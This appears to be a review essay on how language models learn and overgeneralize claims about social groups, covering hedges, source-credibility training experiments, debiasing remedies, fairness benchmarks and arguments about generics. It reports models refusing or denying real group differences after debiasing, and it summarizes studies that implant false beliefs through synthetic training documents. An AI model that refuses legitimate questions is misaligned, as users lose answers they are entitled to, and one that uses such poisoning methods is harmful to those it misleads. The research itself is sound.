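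Learning to write hedges is different from learning to draw weaker conclusions from hedged text. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) presents a training method that adds hedges to a model's answers according to its confidence. The method is designed to change how the model words its claims without changing the claims themselves. By analogy, a model that has read "some Zarpies are rude" many times might repeat the word "some" and still predict that the next Zarpie will be rude.

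### Learning which text to trust

The best evidence that a marker in training text can change how much a model learns from it comes from Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They started with facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced most of the names with meaningless aliases. The training text then included "definitions" such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is an alias and "qwerty" is a tag. Each tag was a random string of six characters, so the model couldn't know beforehand what it meant. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages:

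1. The model read definitions with two different tags, along with questions and answers about the aliases. For one tag, the answers always fitted the definition, so if "xyz" was Cleopatra, the text said that xyz was a queen. For the other tag, the answers never fitted. A definition might give "abc" as Socrates while the answers put abc in the United Kingdom.
2. The model read definitions of new aliases with the same two tags, but no questions or answers about them. Treating the tags differently didn't help it predict this text.

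Afterwards, the researchers asked the model about the new aliases. Its answers agreed with a definition more often when that definition had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 repetitions, and it was larger when the researchers asked directly for the person's name. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and grew with model size. It also appeared when the tag came before an ordinary sentence beginning "According to many texts", which is closer to how people write.

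In another version, 95 percent of the definitions with the reliable tag were true, and 95 percent of those with the unreliable tag were false. The model learned the false definitions with the reliable tag better than the true definitions with the unreliable tag, even though it had been trained on answers that contradicted the false ones.

A further result makes this less encouraging for hedges. The researchers gave some of the new definitions a third tag that the model had never seen, and the model did better on questions about names with this tag than with the reliable one. So it may have learned to discount the unreliable tag more than to trust the reliable one, although the new tag's advantage disappeared when the researchers combined the two stages.

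The model also seems not to have stored which tag a definition had. A simple classifier couldn't identify an alias's tag from the model's internal states while the model answered questions about that alias. If hedges work the same way, "might" could make a model learn a claim about Zarpies less strongly, but the model wouldn't store the fact that the claim had been uncertain and couldn't warn a user about it.

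The third result comes from a small side experiment that skipped the first stage and used "is" and "isn't" as the tags. The model was better at naming the person after "is" than after "isn't", but "is" had no advantage on questions about other facts, such as which country the person lived in. If "isn't" in a definition can lose its effect when the model answers indirect questions, "might" could easily lose its effect too.

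*Taken out of context* (2023) reports a stronger effect in a simpler task. GPT-3 was trained on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots from two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, which described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included descriptions that named no source but matched one of the two. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20. When the unsourced descriptions had matched TechNews for at least 75 percent of the first 40, the model gave the TechNews description 92 to 100 percent of the time. When they had matched each source equally often, it did so 60 percent of the time. This task only required the model to recall a description. Early experiments that required it to act on the description from the more reliable source were inconclusive.

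### When credibility makes little difference

Slocum and colleagues, whose experiments on implanting false claims with synthetic documents appeared in the last section, tested whether a document's apparent credibility matters. They had Claude revise the documents in several ways and trained a new model on each version. They also added warnings that the documents were false. The first three rows below start from poor documents, with contradictions, vague statements and placeholders such as "[Name Here]". The other rows start from good documents.

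| Change to the documents | Effect on the model's belief |
|---|---|
| Make them consistent with one account of the facts | Much stronger |
| State the claim more clearly and directly | Much stronger |
| Make them more realistic | Much less effect than the two changes above |
| Use famous, invented or no people and institutions | No difference |
| Replace technical language with everyday language | Weaker on some tests |
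| Add a warning that the document is false | Weaker only for obviously false claims |

The result for technical language is hard to interpret, because these revisions changed much more of the text than swapping names did. The warnings are more relevant to hedging. One version stated at the top of every document that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. Another also listed which parts were untrue. Neither warning did much to protect the model from plausible false claims, although the model easily recognized such documents as untrustworthy when asked about them directly.

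Framing did work when the researchers trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that certain false claims were true. When they later removed the instruction, the model no longer treated the claims as true. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. The same instruction was less effective in documents than in conversations, so it isn't clear that a phrase like "imagine that" on a web page would have this effect.

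### Why the results may differ

In the first stage of training, Krasheninnikov and colleagues taught their model what each tag meant by showing it about a thousand definitions with that tag, along with answers that showed whether the definitions were useful. Slocum and colleagues' documents included nothing comparable. A model might know from its earlier training that a famous university is more reliable than an unknown institute, but web pages seldom come with answers showing which source was right.

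According to *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models clearly prefer more credible sources when a prompt contains conflicting claims, but they may not use credibility this way while training changes their parameters. The same distinction applies to hedges. The two models that Padmanabhan and colleagues tested treated "some bears" and "bears" differently in a prompt, but that doesn't show that they would learn different things from training on the two phrases.

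The amount of text could also explain the difference. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents for each claim, and the model's belief in the plausible claims was already close to the maximum on some tests, where a small effect of credibility would be hard to see. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used a single short definition for each alias, which the model read ten times in the second stage. Repeating the credibility test with 2,000 documents, where belief is only beginning to form, would help separate the two explanations.

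Finally, Slocum and colleagues' documents all supported the same claim, so the model had no conflict between sources to resolve, whereas TechNews and BusinessNews contradicted each other about every chatbot. Ordinary text about social groups is more like the chatbot case because it contains plenty of disagreement, but it rarely shows as clearly which source was right.

Both lines of research concern whether a claim is true, so they are more relevant to "might" and "the study suggests" than to quantifiers. A reliable source for a figure of 12 percent is a reason to believe that figure, and a model that ignores the source can still learn the right number. The finding about direct statements may apply more widely. Hedged text is often less direct, so it might give the model a weaker belief even if the model learns nothing about what hedges mean. But the documents in that experiment may have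 been vague for reasons other than hedging, such as hardly mentioning the claim.

Other training experiments involve real groups but don't isolate the effect of hedging. Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij (2021), in *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious*, trained older language models further on different news sources and found that stereotypes about social groups can shift quickly. But news sources differ in which groups they cover and what they say about them, as well as in how carefully they generalize.

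### A proposed experiment

The following experiment is a proposal. It would train copies of the same model on text about an invented group in which 30 percent of members hum while they work. The group needs a new name. Zarpies appear in many published studies of essentialism, and Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues have published sentences such as "flirels are smart", so a model may have read about either. The example here uses "Dovlins", who live next to the "Kerrits". Each copy of the model would read one version of the text:

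| Version | Sentences about humming |
|---|---|
| Generic | Dovlins hum while they work |
| "Some" | Some Dovlins hum while they work |
| Percentage | 30 percent of Dovlins hum while they work |
| "Might" | Dovlins might hum while they work |
| Individual reports | Dara, a Dovlin, hums while she works. Pell, a Dovlin, doesn't hum while he works |
| Individual reports without the group | Dara hums while she works. Pell doesn't hum while he works |

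In both versions with individual reports, 30 percent of the people would hum. All six versions would contain the same amount of text, the same number of sentences about humming, and the same background information about where Dovlins live and what they eat. Without that background, the last version would not mention Dovlins at all, and a model trained on it would give answers about them that are useless as a comparison.

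Sutradhar and Roger implanted a single fact by training a model once on each of 10,000 documents. That number is reasonable here too, with a second set of models trained on 2,000 documents in case the larger number hides the effect of the hedges. Slocum and colleagues paid about 80 dollars for 40,000 documents. At that rate, 10,000 would cost about 20 dollars, and six versions for each of three invented groups would cost roughly 360 dollars, before the cost of training. The three groups should have different traits, at least one of them unpleasant, and every trait should appear in all six versions.

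The hardest part may be keeping the versions separate. Models often drop hedges when they write or rewrite text, and a few thousand stray sentences like "Dovlins hum" would spoil the version with "some". A search for hedging words wouldn't find these mistakes, because the hedge is missing. The researchers would have to check every sentence that mentions both Dovlins and humming. It would be safer to write each document once, with a gap for these sentences, and fill the gap differently in each version.

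After training, the researchers would ask for the percentage of Dovlins who hum, the probability that a new Dovlin hums, and whether a baby with Dovlin parents who grows up among the Kerrits will hum. Four hypotheses predict different results:

| Hypothesis | Stated percentage | Probability for a new Dovlin | Essentialist answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model loses the hedge | The same in the first five versions, lower in the last | The same pattern | The same pattern |
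| The model learns what the hedge means | About 30 after percentages and labelled individual reports, higher after generics | Matches the stated percentage | Much the same in every version |
| The model learns only to repeat the hedge | About 30 after percentages, higher after generics | As high after hedged sentences as after generics | As common after hedged sentences as after generics |
| The generic form marks a group as a real kind | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Most common after generics and "might" |

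The labelled individual reports are a strict test of the first hypothesis. Most of them describe someone who does not hum, but "Dovlin" and "hums" or "hum" still appear together. If the model gives the same high percentage as after generics, it has learned little more than an association between the words.

Tessler and Goodman's model of generics allows a more exact prediction for the second hypothesis. A reader who considers every percentage equally likely should estimate about 67 percent after the generic, about 50 after "some" (or a little lower if it suggests "not all"), and between 50 and 67 after "might". Even a reader who interprets "some" perfectly could therefore overestimate the true figure of 30 percent by a wide margin. This would be a limitation of the word, because the training text would not have given the correct number. A real language model will have its own expectations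 about humming, so the researchers should measure these before training and adjust the predictions.

The version with "might" is the most informative about the fourth hypothesis. "Dovlins might hum" weakens the claim but still uses the group's name the way a generic does. If the form of the sentence encourages essentialism, "might" should reduce it much less than "some" or a percentage would. Rhodes and colleagues' account of children suggests this result, though it may not apply to a language model, which has no speaker to interpret.

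The researchers could also add a first stage like the one in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment. The model would read claims about other invented groups, then documents that confirm nearly all of the plain claims but only half of the claims with "might". If "might" weakened the model's beliefs about Dovlins only after this stage, the model would need evidence that hedged claims are less reliable before hedging could affect its beliefs. Adding "might" to existing text would then achieve little on its own.

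A hedge that works for Dovlins could have a different effect for a real group, because the model has already learned associations with real groups. Suppose a model estimates that 40 percent of women are anxious about maths. Training it on a sentence that puts the figure at 12 percent should lower its estimate, while the same sentence about an unfamiliar group could introduce a new stereotype.

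## Which remedies reduce overgeneralization about groups, and at what cost?

Developers can try to reduce overgeneralization by changing a model's training text, training the finished model further, or giving it instructions and checking its answers when people use it. Any of these remedies can go too far and make the model deny real differences between groups. For example, a model that has learned never to distinguish between groups will stop claiming that girls like pink, but it may also claim that men get breast cancer as often as women do.

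### Cleaning the training text

The simplest filter deletes every sentence that contains both a group and a trait from a list of stereotypes about it. Davani and colleagues labelled such sentences in nine languages, and even when the trait was an offensive stereotype, only 7.8 percent generalized about the group. This suggests that the filter would remove about twelve other sentences for each generalization. It would also remove far more ordinary text about individual people for some groups than for others, and models learn from this text how much members of a group differ.

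A classifier that recognizes generalizations would make fewer such mistakes, but it would miss any that are spread over two sentences. In an example from Davani and colleagues, a writer describes meeting a French man at a train station and then adds, "Of course, he was rude!" Developers also have to decide what to do with sentences that only mention a generalization. Davani and colleagues say a filter on a chatbot's replies can arguably let these through, but people who curate training data may have to deal with them. Deleting them all from training data would probably be a mistake, because it would also delete objections to stereotypes, which have to mention the stereotype.

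A recent project combined filtering with balancing. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, had a language model look for possible stereotypes in sentences that mention gender, religion or age. Their software scored how strongly the wording of each one expressed a stereotype and deleted those above a threshold. It also measured how unevenly the text mentions different groups:

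imbalance = ½ × Σ |sᵢ − 1/M|

Here sᵢ is group i's share of the words that name a group, and M is the number of groups. If 75 percent of the gendered words in a text are male, the imbalance is ½ × (0.25 + 0.25), or 0.25. The software lowers it by rewriting some sentences about the larger group, so that "he repaired the engine" becomes "she repaired the engine". A more careful version also checks grammar and context, because swapping words can produce nonsensical phrases such as "pregnant grandfather".

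Cleaning the text reduced both stereotypes and imbalance in it. But further training existing models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the cleaned text did not consistently improve their results on bias benchmarks, possibly because they had already learned from a huge amount of uncleaned text. The small models that Trhlik and colleagues trained from scratch did become less biased after similar changes.

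Some remedies that seemed successful in earlier work may not have been. Görge and colleagues point out that researchers often ignore the effect of further training itself. If they compare a model trained on cleaned text with the original model alone, they can mistake that effect for an effect of the cleaning. Görge and colleagues also cite research that found that an older remedy, editing word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model), had no effect on bias in applications or made it worse. Another study they cite found that swapping groups in training text often hides a bias instead of removing it.

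Balancing also corrects only part of a stereotype. Suppose a corpus has 80 sentences about anxious women and 20 about anxious men. If developers add a gender-reversed copy of each, there are 100 of each kind. A model trained on this corpus is less likely to link anxiety with women in particular, but it may overestimate how many men are anxious, as well as how many women. And if women are somewhat more anxious than men, the corpus no longer reflects that difference.

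Automatic filters can also delete evidence against a stereotype. *Detecting Stereotypes and Anti-stereotypes the Correct Way Using Social Psychological Underpinnings* (Shejole and Bhattacharyya, 2025) found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters often make mistakes when detecting anti-stereotypes. Görge and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model to detect stereotypes, and a filter like this might delete "women are brilliant engineers". It's unclear how much of a loss that would be, since even generics that contradict a stereotype were associated with more gender essentialism in children.

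Developers could also label generalizations and leave them in the text, but this helps only if the model learns to discount the labeled sentences. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, explicit warnings did little to protect models from plausible falsehoods.

Rewriting generics with quantifiers would keep more of the information, but somebody has to choose the quantifier. "Some girls like pink" is unlikely to be false but conveys little, "most girls like pink" may be false, and a percentage requires a survey. If a language model does the rewriting, it will have to guess, and models tend to exaggerate differences between groups. The new text could then present that model's stereotypes as precise-looking figures. Nobody seems to have tested how this kind of rewriting affects a model's generalizations about groups.

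### When equal treatment is the wrong answer

The United States has historically drafted men but not women into the army. An American synagogue may insist on hiring a Jewish director, while a software company usually can't consider religion in hiring. A model that treats all groups alike will get the draft and the synagogue wrong, and most fairness tests wouldn't detect these errors. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 of these tests and found that 32 were based on the idea that a fair model ignores group membership.

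They therefore built eight new tests with 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. In half of the questions, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. Four of the tests are about facts and laws, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation. The other four are about values, such as who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party. Each model gets two scores:

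difference awareness = D ÷ (number of questions with a difference)

contextual awareness = D ÷ (D + F)

D is the number of real differences that the model gets right, and F is the number of times it picks one group when it should have treated both alike. Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 real differences right and wrongly picks a group 100 times when it should have treated both alike. It scores 400/1,000, or 0.4, for difference awareness and 400/500, or 0.8, for contextual awareness. The two scores need to be read together, because a model that picks a group every time, and always picks correctly when there is a difference, scores 1.0 for difference awareness but 0.5 for contextual awareness.

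In late 2024, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 on popular older tests but rarely reached 0.75 on the new ones. Across ten models, the more capable ones had higher contextual awareness, meaning that a larger share of the group differences they identified were real. They did not have higher difference awareness, which means they didn't identify more of the real differences.

The tests about values are weaker evidence of error than the factual tests, because someone can fail them without being misinformed. One question is whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black management analysts, and "yes" is scored as correct because Black Americans are underrepresented in that job. Somebody who opposes affirmative action would get every such question wrong. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and let users choose which tests fit their values.

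### Training a model to recognize real differences

Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, used the same eight tests to train models. Their models didn't answer the questions but had to decide whether a correct answer depends on a difference between the groups, and explain why. For example, religion is relevant when a Catholic diocese hires a director of religious education, but ethnicity isn't relevant when a company hires a software engineer. The training had three stages:

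1. A teacher model saw the correct decisions and wrote short explanations, and a smaller model trained on them.
2. A toxicity classifier and another language model looked for explanations that had become more harmful than the smaller model's original ones.
3. The teacher model wrote safer versions of those explanations, and the smaller model trained on these as well.

These are the percentages of correct decisions by Llama 3 8B:

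| Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All | 39.0 | 68.8 |
| With a relevant difference | 65.9 | 65.2 |
| Without one | 11.3 | 72.6 |

The training made the model much better at recognizing when groups have no relevant difference and should be treated alike, but no better at recognizing real differences. Before training, the model gave no usable answer about a quarter of the time, and when it did answer, it nearly always said that a difference mattered.

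This differs from the usual picture of an overcautious model, perhaps because it is easier to decide that a difference is relevant than to state it. A model may say that ancestry matters for the risk of a disease and then refuse to say whose risk is higher. Pan and colleagues also tried 280 open-ended questions about medicine, law, policy and education. Refusals on these questions fell from 34.3 to 3.0 percent, and the share of answers that handled group differences appropriately rose from 39.8 to 77.5 percent.

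The first stage of training had a side effect that the researchers call harm drift. In their example, the model correctly decides that the diocese may prefer Catholics, but explains that "Catholics possess superior moral understanding". This turns a fact about employment law into a generic about Catholics. The later stages reduced such cases by 72.6 percent. But Pan and colleagues describe looking for harmful explanations in the test questions and then training on safer versions of those explanations, so the reduction may be smaller for new questions.

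Ordinary instruction tuning is less targeted. The results described earlier suggest that it mostly teaches models to abstain and is less effective for invented groups than for real ones. There is less evidence on preference tuning, which trains a model on people's choices between answers. In one earlier study, it reduced only open bias.

### Asking a model to be unbiased

Users who can't retrain a chatbot can still tell it to avoid stereotypes. Wang and colleagues tried four such instructions on three of their larger models, and difference awareness fell in nearly every case. The instructions affected scores most on the tests about values, but they also made models change correct factual answers. For example, a model correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but after being instructed it said that neither sex was. Some of the decline is to be expected, because one of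 the four instructions falsely told the model that considering any protected characteristic was illegal.

Newer models can react just as strongly. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the four tests about values. After each answer they asked the question again, either with an instruction to remove bias or avoid stereotypes or with no further instruction, and averaged the results. GPT-5.6 Luna's difference awareness fell from 17 to 1 percent when it had to choose the more harmful of two assumptions about people. But the Chinese model GLM-5.1 improved from 13 to 49 percent at recognizing which of two offensive phrases was worse.

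The researchers also tested a two-step prompt. The model first decides whether group membership is relevant and then answers the question. This gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. The cost becomes clear when the questions without a difference are included. These are the percentages of correct answers about affirmative action:

| Model and prompt | One group needs extra help | Neither does | All questions |
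|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, plain question | 77 | 44 | 60 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, asked again | 25 | 91 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, two steps | 90 | 14 | 52 |
| GLM-5.1, plain question | 12 | 99 | 55 |
| GLM-5.1, asked again | 7 | 99 | 53 |
| GLM-5.1, two steps | 79 | 63 | 71 |

Zhang and colleagues report the figures for "one group needs extra help" and "all questions". The figures for "neither does" can be calculated from those if the models gave the same number of usable answers to both kinds of question.

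For GPT-5.6 Luna, the prompts mainly changed how readily it picked a group. In the first step of the two-step prompt, it judged group membership relevant to 97 percent of these questions, when it was relevant to only half. GLM-5.1 had the opposite problem of almost never picking a group, and the two-step prompt made it more accurate overall. The same instruction can therefore help one model and harm another, and a test that covers only one kind of question can't show which will happen. The researchers limited answers to a single token, so models that can reason before they answer might do better.

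A user can be more specific by asking for numbers, and can then check the answer to a question like "What percentage of girls like pink, and what percentage of boys?" The figures may still be wrong, as they were when models exaggerated the gap between Democrats and Republicans. For factual questions, Wang and colleagues suggest having the model look up documents first. Even an accurate percentage might not change how the model judges an individual girl, because people's generic beliefs predict such judgments better than their percentage estimates do. No one seems to have directly tested in models whether asking for numbers reduces overgeneralization.

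Developers can also restrict how a model explains its answer. Pan and colleagues had their models answer twice. If the first answer said that group membership didn't matter, the second could only say so, in one or two sentences. If the first said that it did matter, the second could use up to four sentences to explain why. This leaves little room for generalizations about groups, such as remarks about the moral understanding of Catholics, but it requires generating every answer twice.

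### Answering somebody else's stereotype

A chatbot may also have to reply to a user who states a stereotype. Allaway, Taneja and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Countering Essentialism through Social Bias Reasoning*, compared five kinds of reply. For "Scots are drunkards", they would look roughly like this:

| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Individual exceptions | Ewan McGregor is not a drunkard |
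| Exceptional subgroups | Scottish babies are not drunkards |
| Another group | Americans can also be drunkards |
| People in general | Lots of people can be drunkards |
| Tolerance | All groups of people deserve tolerance |

The 227 stereotypes, about 25 groups, came from annotated social media posts, and software generated the replies to them. Three online workers per stereotype imagined they were content moderators and picked the two replies they thought most effective. They chose "lots of people" most often and the two kinds of exception least often. Workers who agreed with the stereotype liked "lots of people" even more and exceptions even less.

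Many of the exceptions were bad. The software used GPT-3 to find them, and it offered Michael Jackson and Ryan Reynolds as Ethiopians. Excluding the replies that workers had marked as incorrect didn't change the ranking, but the remaining examples may still have been unconvincing.

For *Beyond Denouncing Hate*, Mun, Vianna and colleagues (2023) wrote the replies by hand, which made the test of exceptions fairer. They compared six kinds of reply to each of ten stereotypes, and online workers again chose the two most convincing. A reply to "women are shallow" could name women philosophers and scientists, blame a history of sexism for the stereotype, mention other qualities that many women have, or point out that women, like every group, have all sorts of personalities. Workers picked this last kind first most often. When both choices were counted, replies that mentioned other qualities ranked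 highest, and exceptions did fairly well. Workers picked simple denunciations of the stereotype first least often.

Both papers call their most popular first choice "broadening", but the two replies have different implications. "Lots of people can be drunkards" implies that drunkenness doesn't distinguish Scots from others, which lowers its cue validity but leaves open whether most Scots drink too much. "Women have all sorts of personalities" implies that women differ from one another, which also casts doubt on the claim that most of them are shallow. The reply about variety therefore seems better for correcting an overestimate of how common a trait is within a group.

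These experiments tested which replies people prefer, not whether the replies weakened anyone's belief in a stereotype. Mun and colleagues have weak evidence about persuasion from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the comments that changed their mind. Stressing variety or something similar appeared in 68.8 percent of successful comments and 64.1 percent of the others. Denouncing appeared in 32.6 percent of successful comments and 36.1 percent of the others. The differences are small, and GPT-4 labelled the comments with only moderate accuracy. People who post on this forum are also unusually willing to change their minds.

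When GPT-4 replied to these posts, it denounced the stereotype 55.6 percent of the time, far more often than the successful commenters did, and gave fewer exceptions. A chatbot that mostly expresses disapproval is using the kind of reply that people found least convincing, and it doesn't give the user better information about the group. Newer models may behave differently.

### Should people avoid generics about social groups?

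Some philosophers think the best remedy is to avoid such generics altogether. In *The Mark of the Plural*, Wodak and Leslie imagine a white family whose Black maid doesn't come to work one morning. The father doesn't consider that she might be ill, and tells his children that Black people are unreliable. According to Wodak and Leslie, he has implied that Black people share a nature different from the family's own, that unreliability is part of it, and that this explains the maid's absence.

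It is uncertain how much of this harm comes from the grammar. The claim about a shared nature depends on experiments with mixed results. If the father had instead said "most Black people are unreliable", his children would still have heard an explanation that ignores the maid's own circumstances. This is close to Jennifer Saul's objection that generics may be no worse than other sweeping statements.

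Wodak and Leslie take another argument for explicit quantifiers from Langton, Haslanger and Anderson (2012), and it doesn't depend on these experiments. If somebody says "Latinos are lazy" and you name many Latinos who work hard, the speaker can reply that they still *tend* to be lazy. If you then show that Latinos have no greater tendency to laziness than anyone else, the speaker can say that it may not be in their nature, but most of them are. The generic lets the speaker keep changing the claim, whereas evidence could refute "70 percent of Latinos are lazy". Langton, Haslanger and Anderson therefore recommend insisting on explicit quantifiers. This reason holds even if Saul is right about essentialism.

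Wodak and Leslie agree that this would be an improvement but think it isn't enough. Listeners may remember a quantified statement as a generic, and one person's careful wording doesn't stop others from using generics. They suggest instead asking the speaker what percentage of Black people are unreliable, what percentage of white people are, and what explains the difference. A chatbot could easily ask a user these questions, although Wodak and Leslie don't report any test of whether the questions change minds. They also admit that a maid can hardly ask her employer such questions.

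Filtering or rewriting generics would not affect remarks like the one in Saul's example, where somebody mentions a violent man's ethnicity. Models could therefore still learn stereotypes from a corpus that contains no generics.

Another philosopher, Katherine Ritchie, defends some generics because they describe injustice. Adding a quantifier to "Black people face discrimination" makes it a worse description. "Some Black people face discrimination" is too weak, since the same is true of almost any group. If the claim is about "all" Black people, readers may look for one exception. If it is about "most," they may argue about the exact number, and the sentence still leaves out that the pattern is systematic. This is a good argument against banning all generics about groups. Gelman (2021), in *Generics in society*, also notes that generics have positive functions, such as helping people make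 meaning, as well as negative ones.

But a quantifier is only one alternative. "Employers are less likely to interview Black applicants than equally qualified white applicants" specifies who discriminates and how, and researchers can test it. It is still a generic, but it generalizes about employers. It covers only one kind of discrimination, whereas Ritchie's sentence covers housing, policing and medicine as well. Her sentence may also have a drawback, because a social explanation doesn't reliably stop people from essentializing a group.

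It seems reasonable for a chatbot to be stricter about generics that attribute a trait to a group than about those that describe how others treat the group. A filter on training data should make the same distinction. If it deleted both "Black people are unreliable" and "Black people face discrimination", the data would still describe differences in income and health but would include less about their causes. Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that when people ignore past and present discrimination, they more easily attribute such differences to something innate. If the same is true of models, removing every generic about groups could make them more essentialist.
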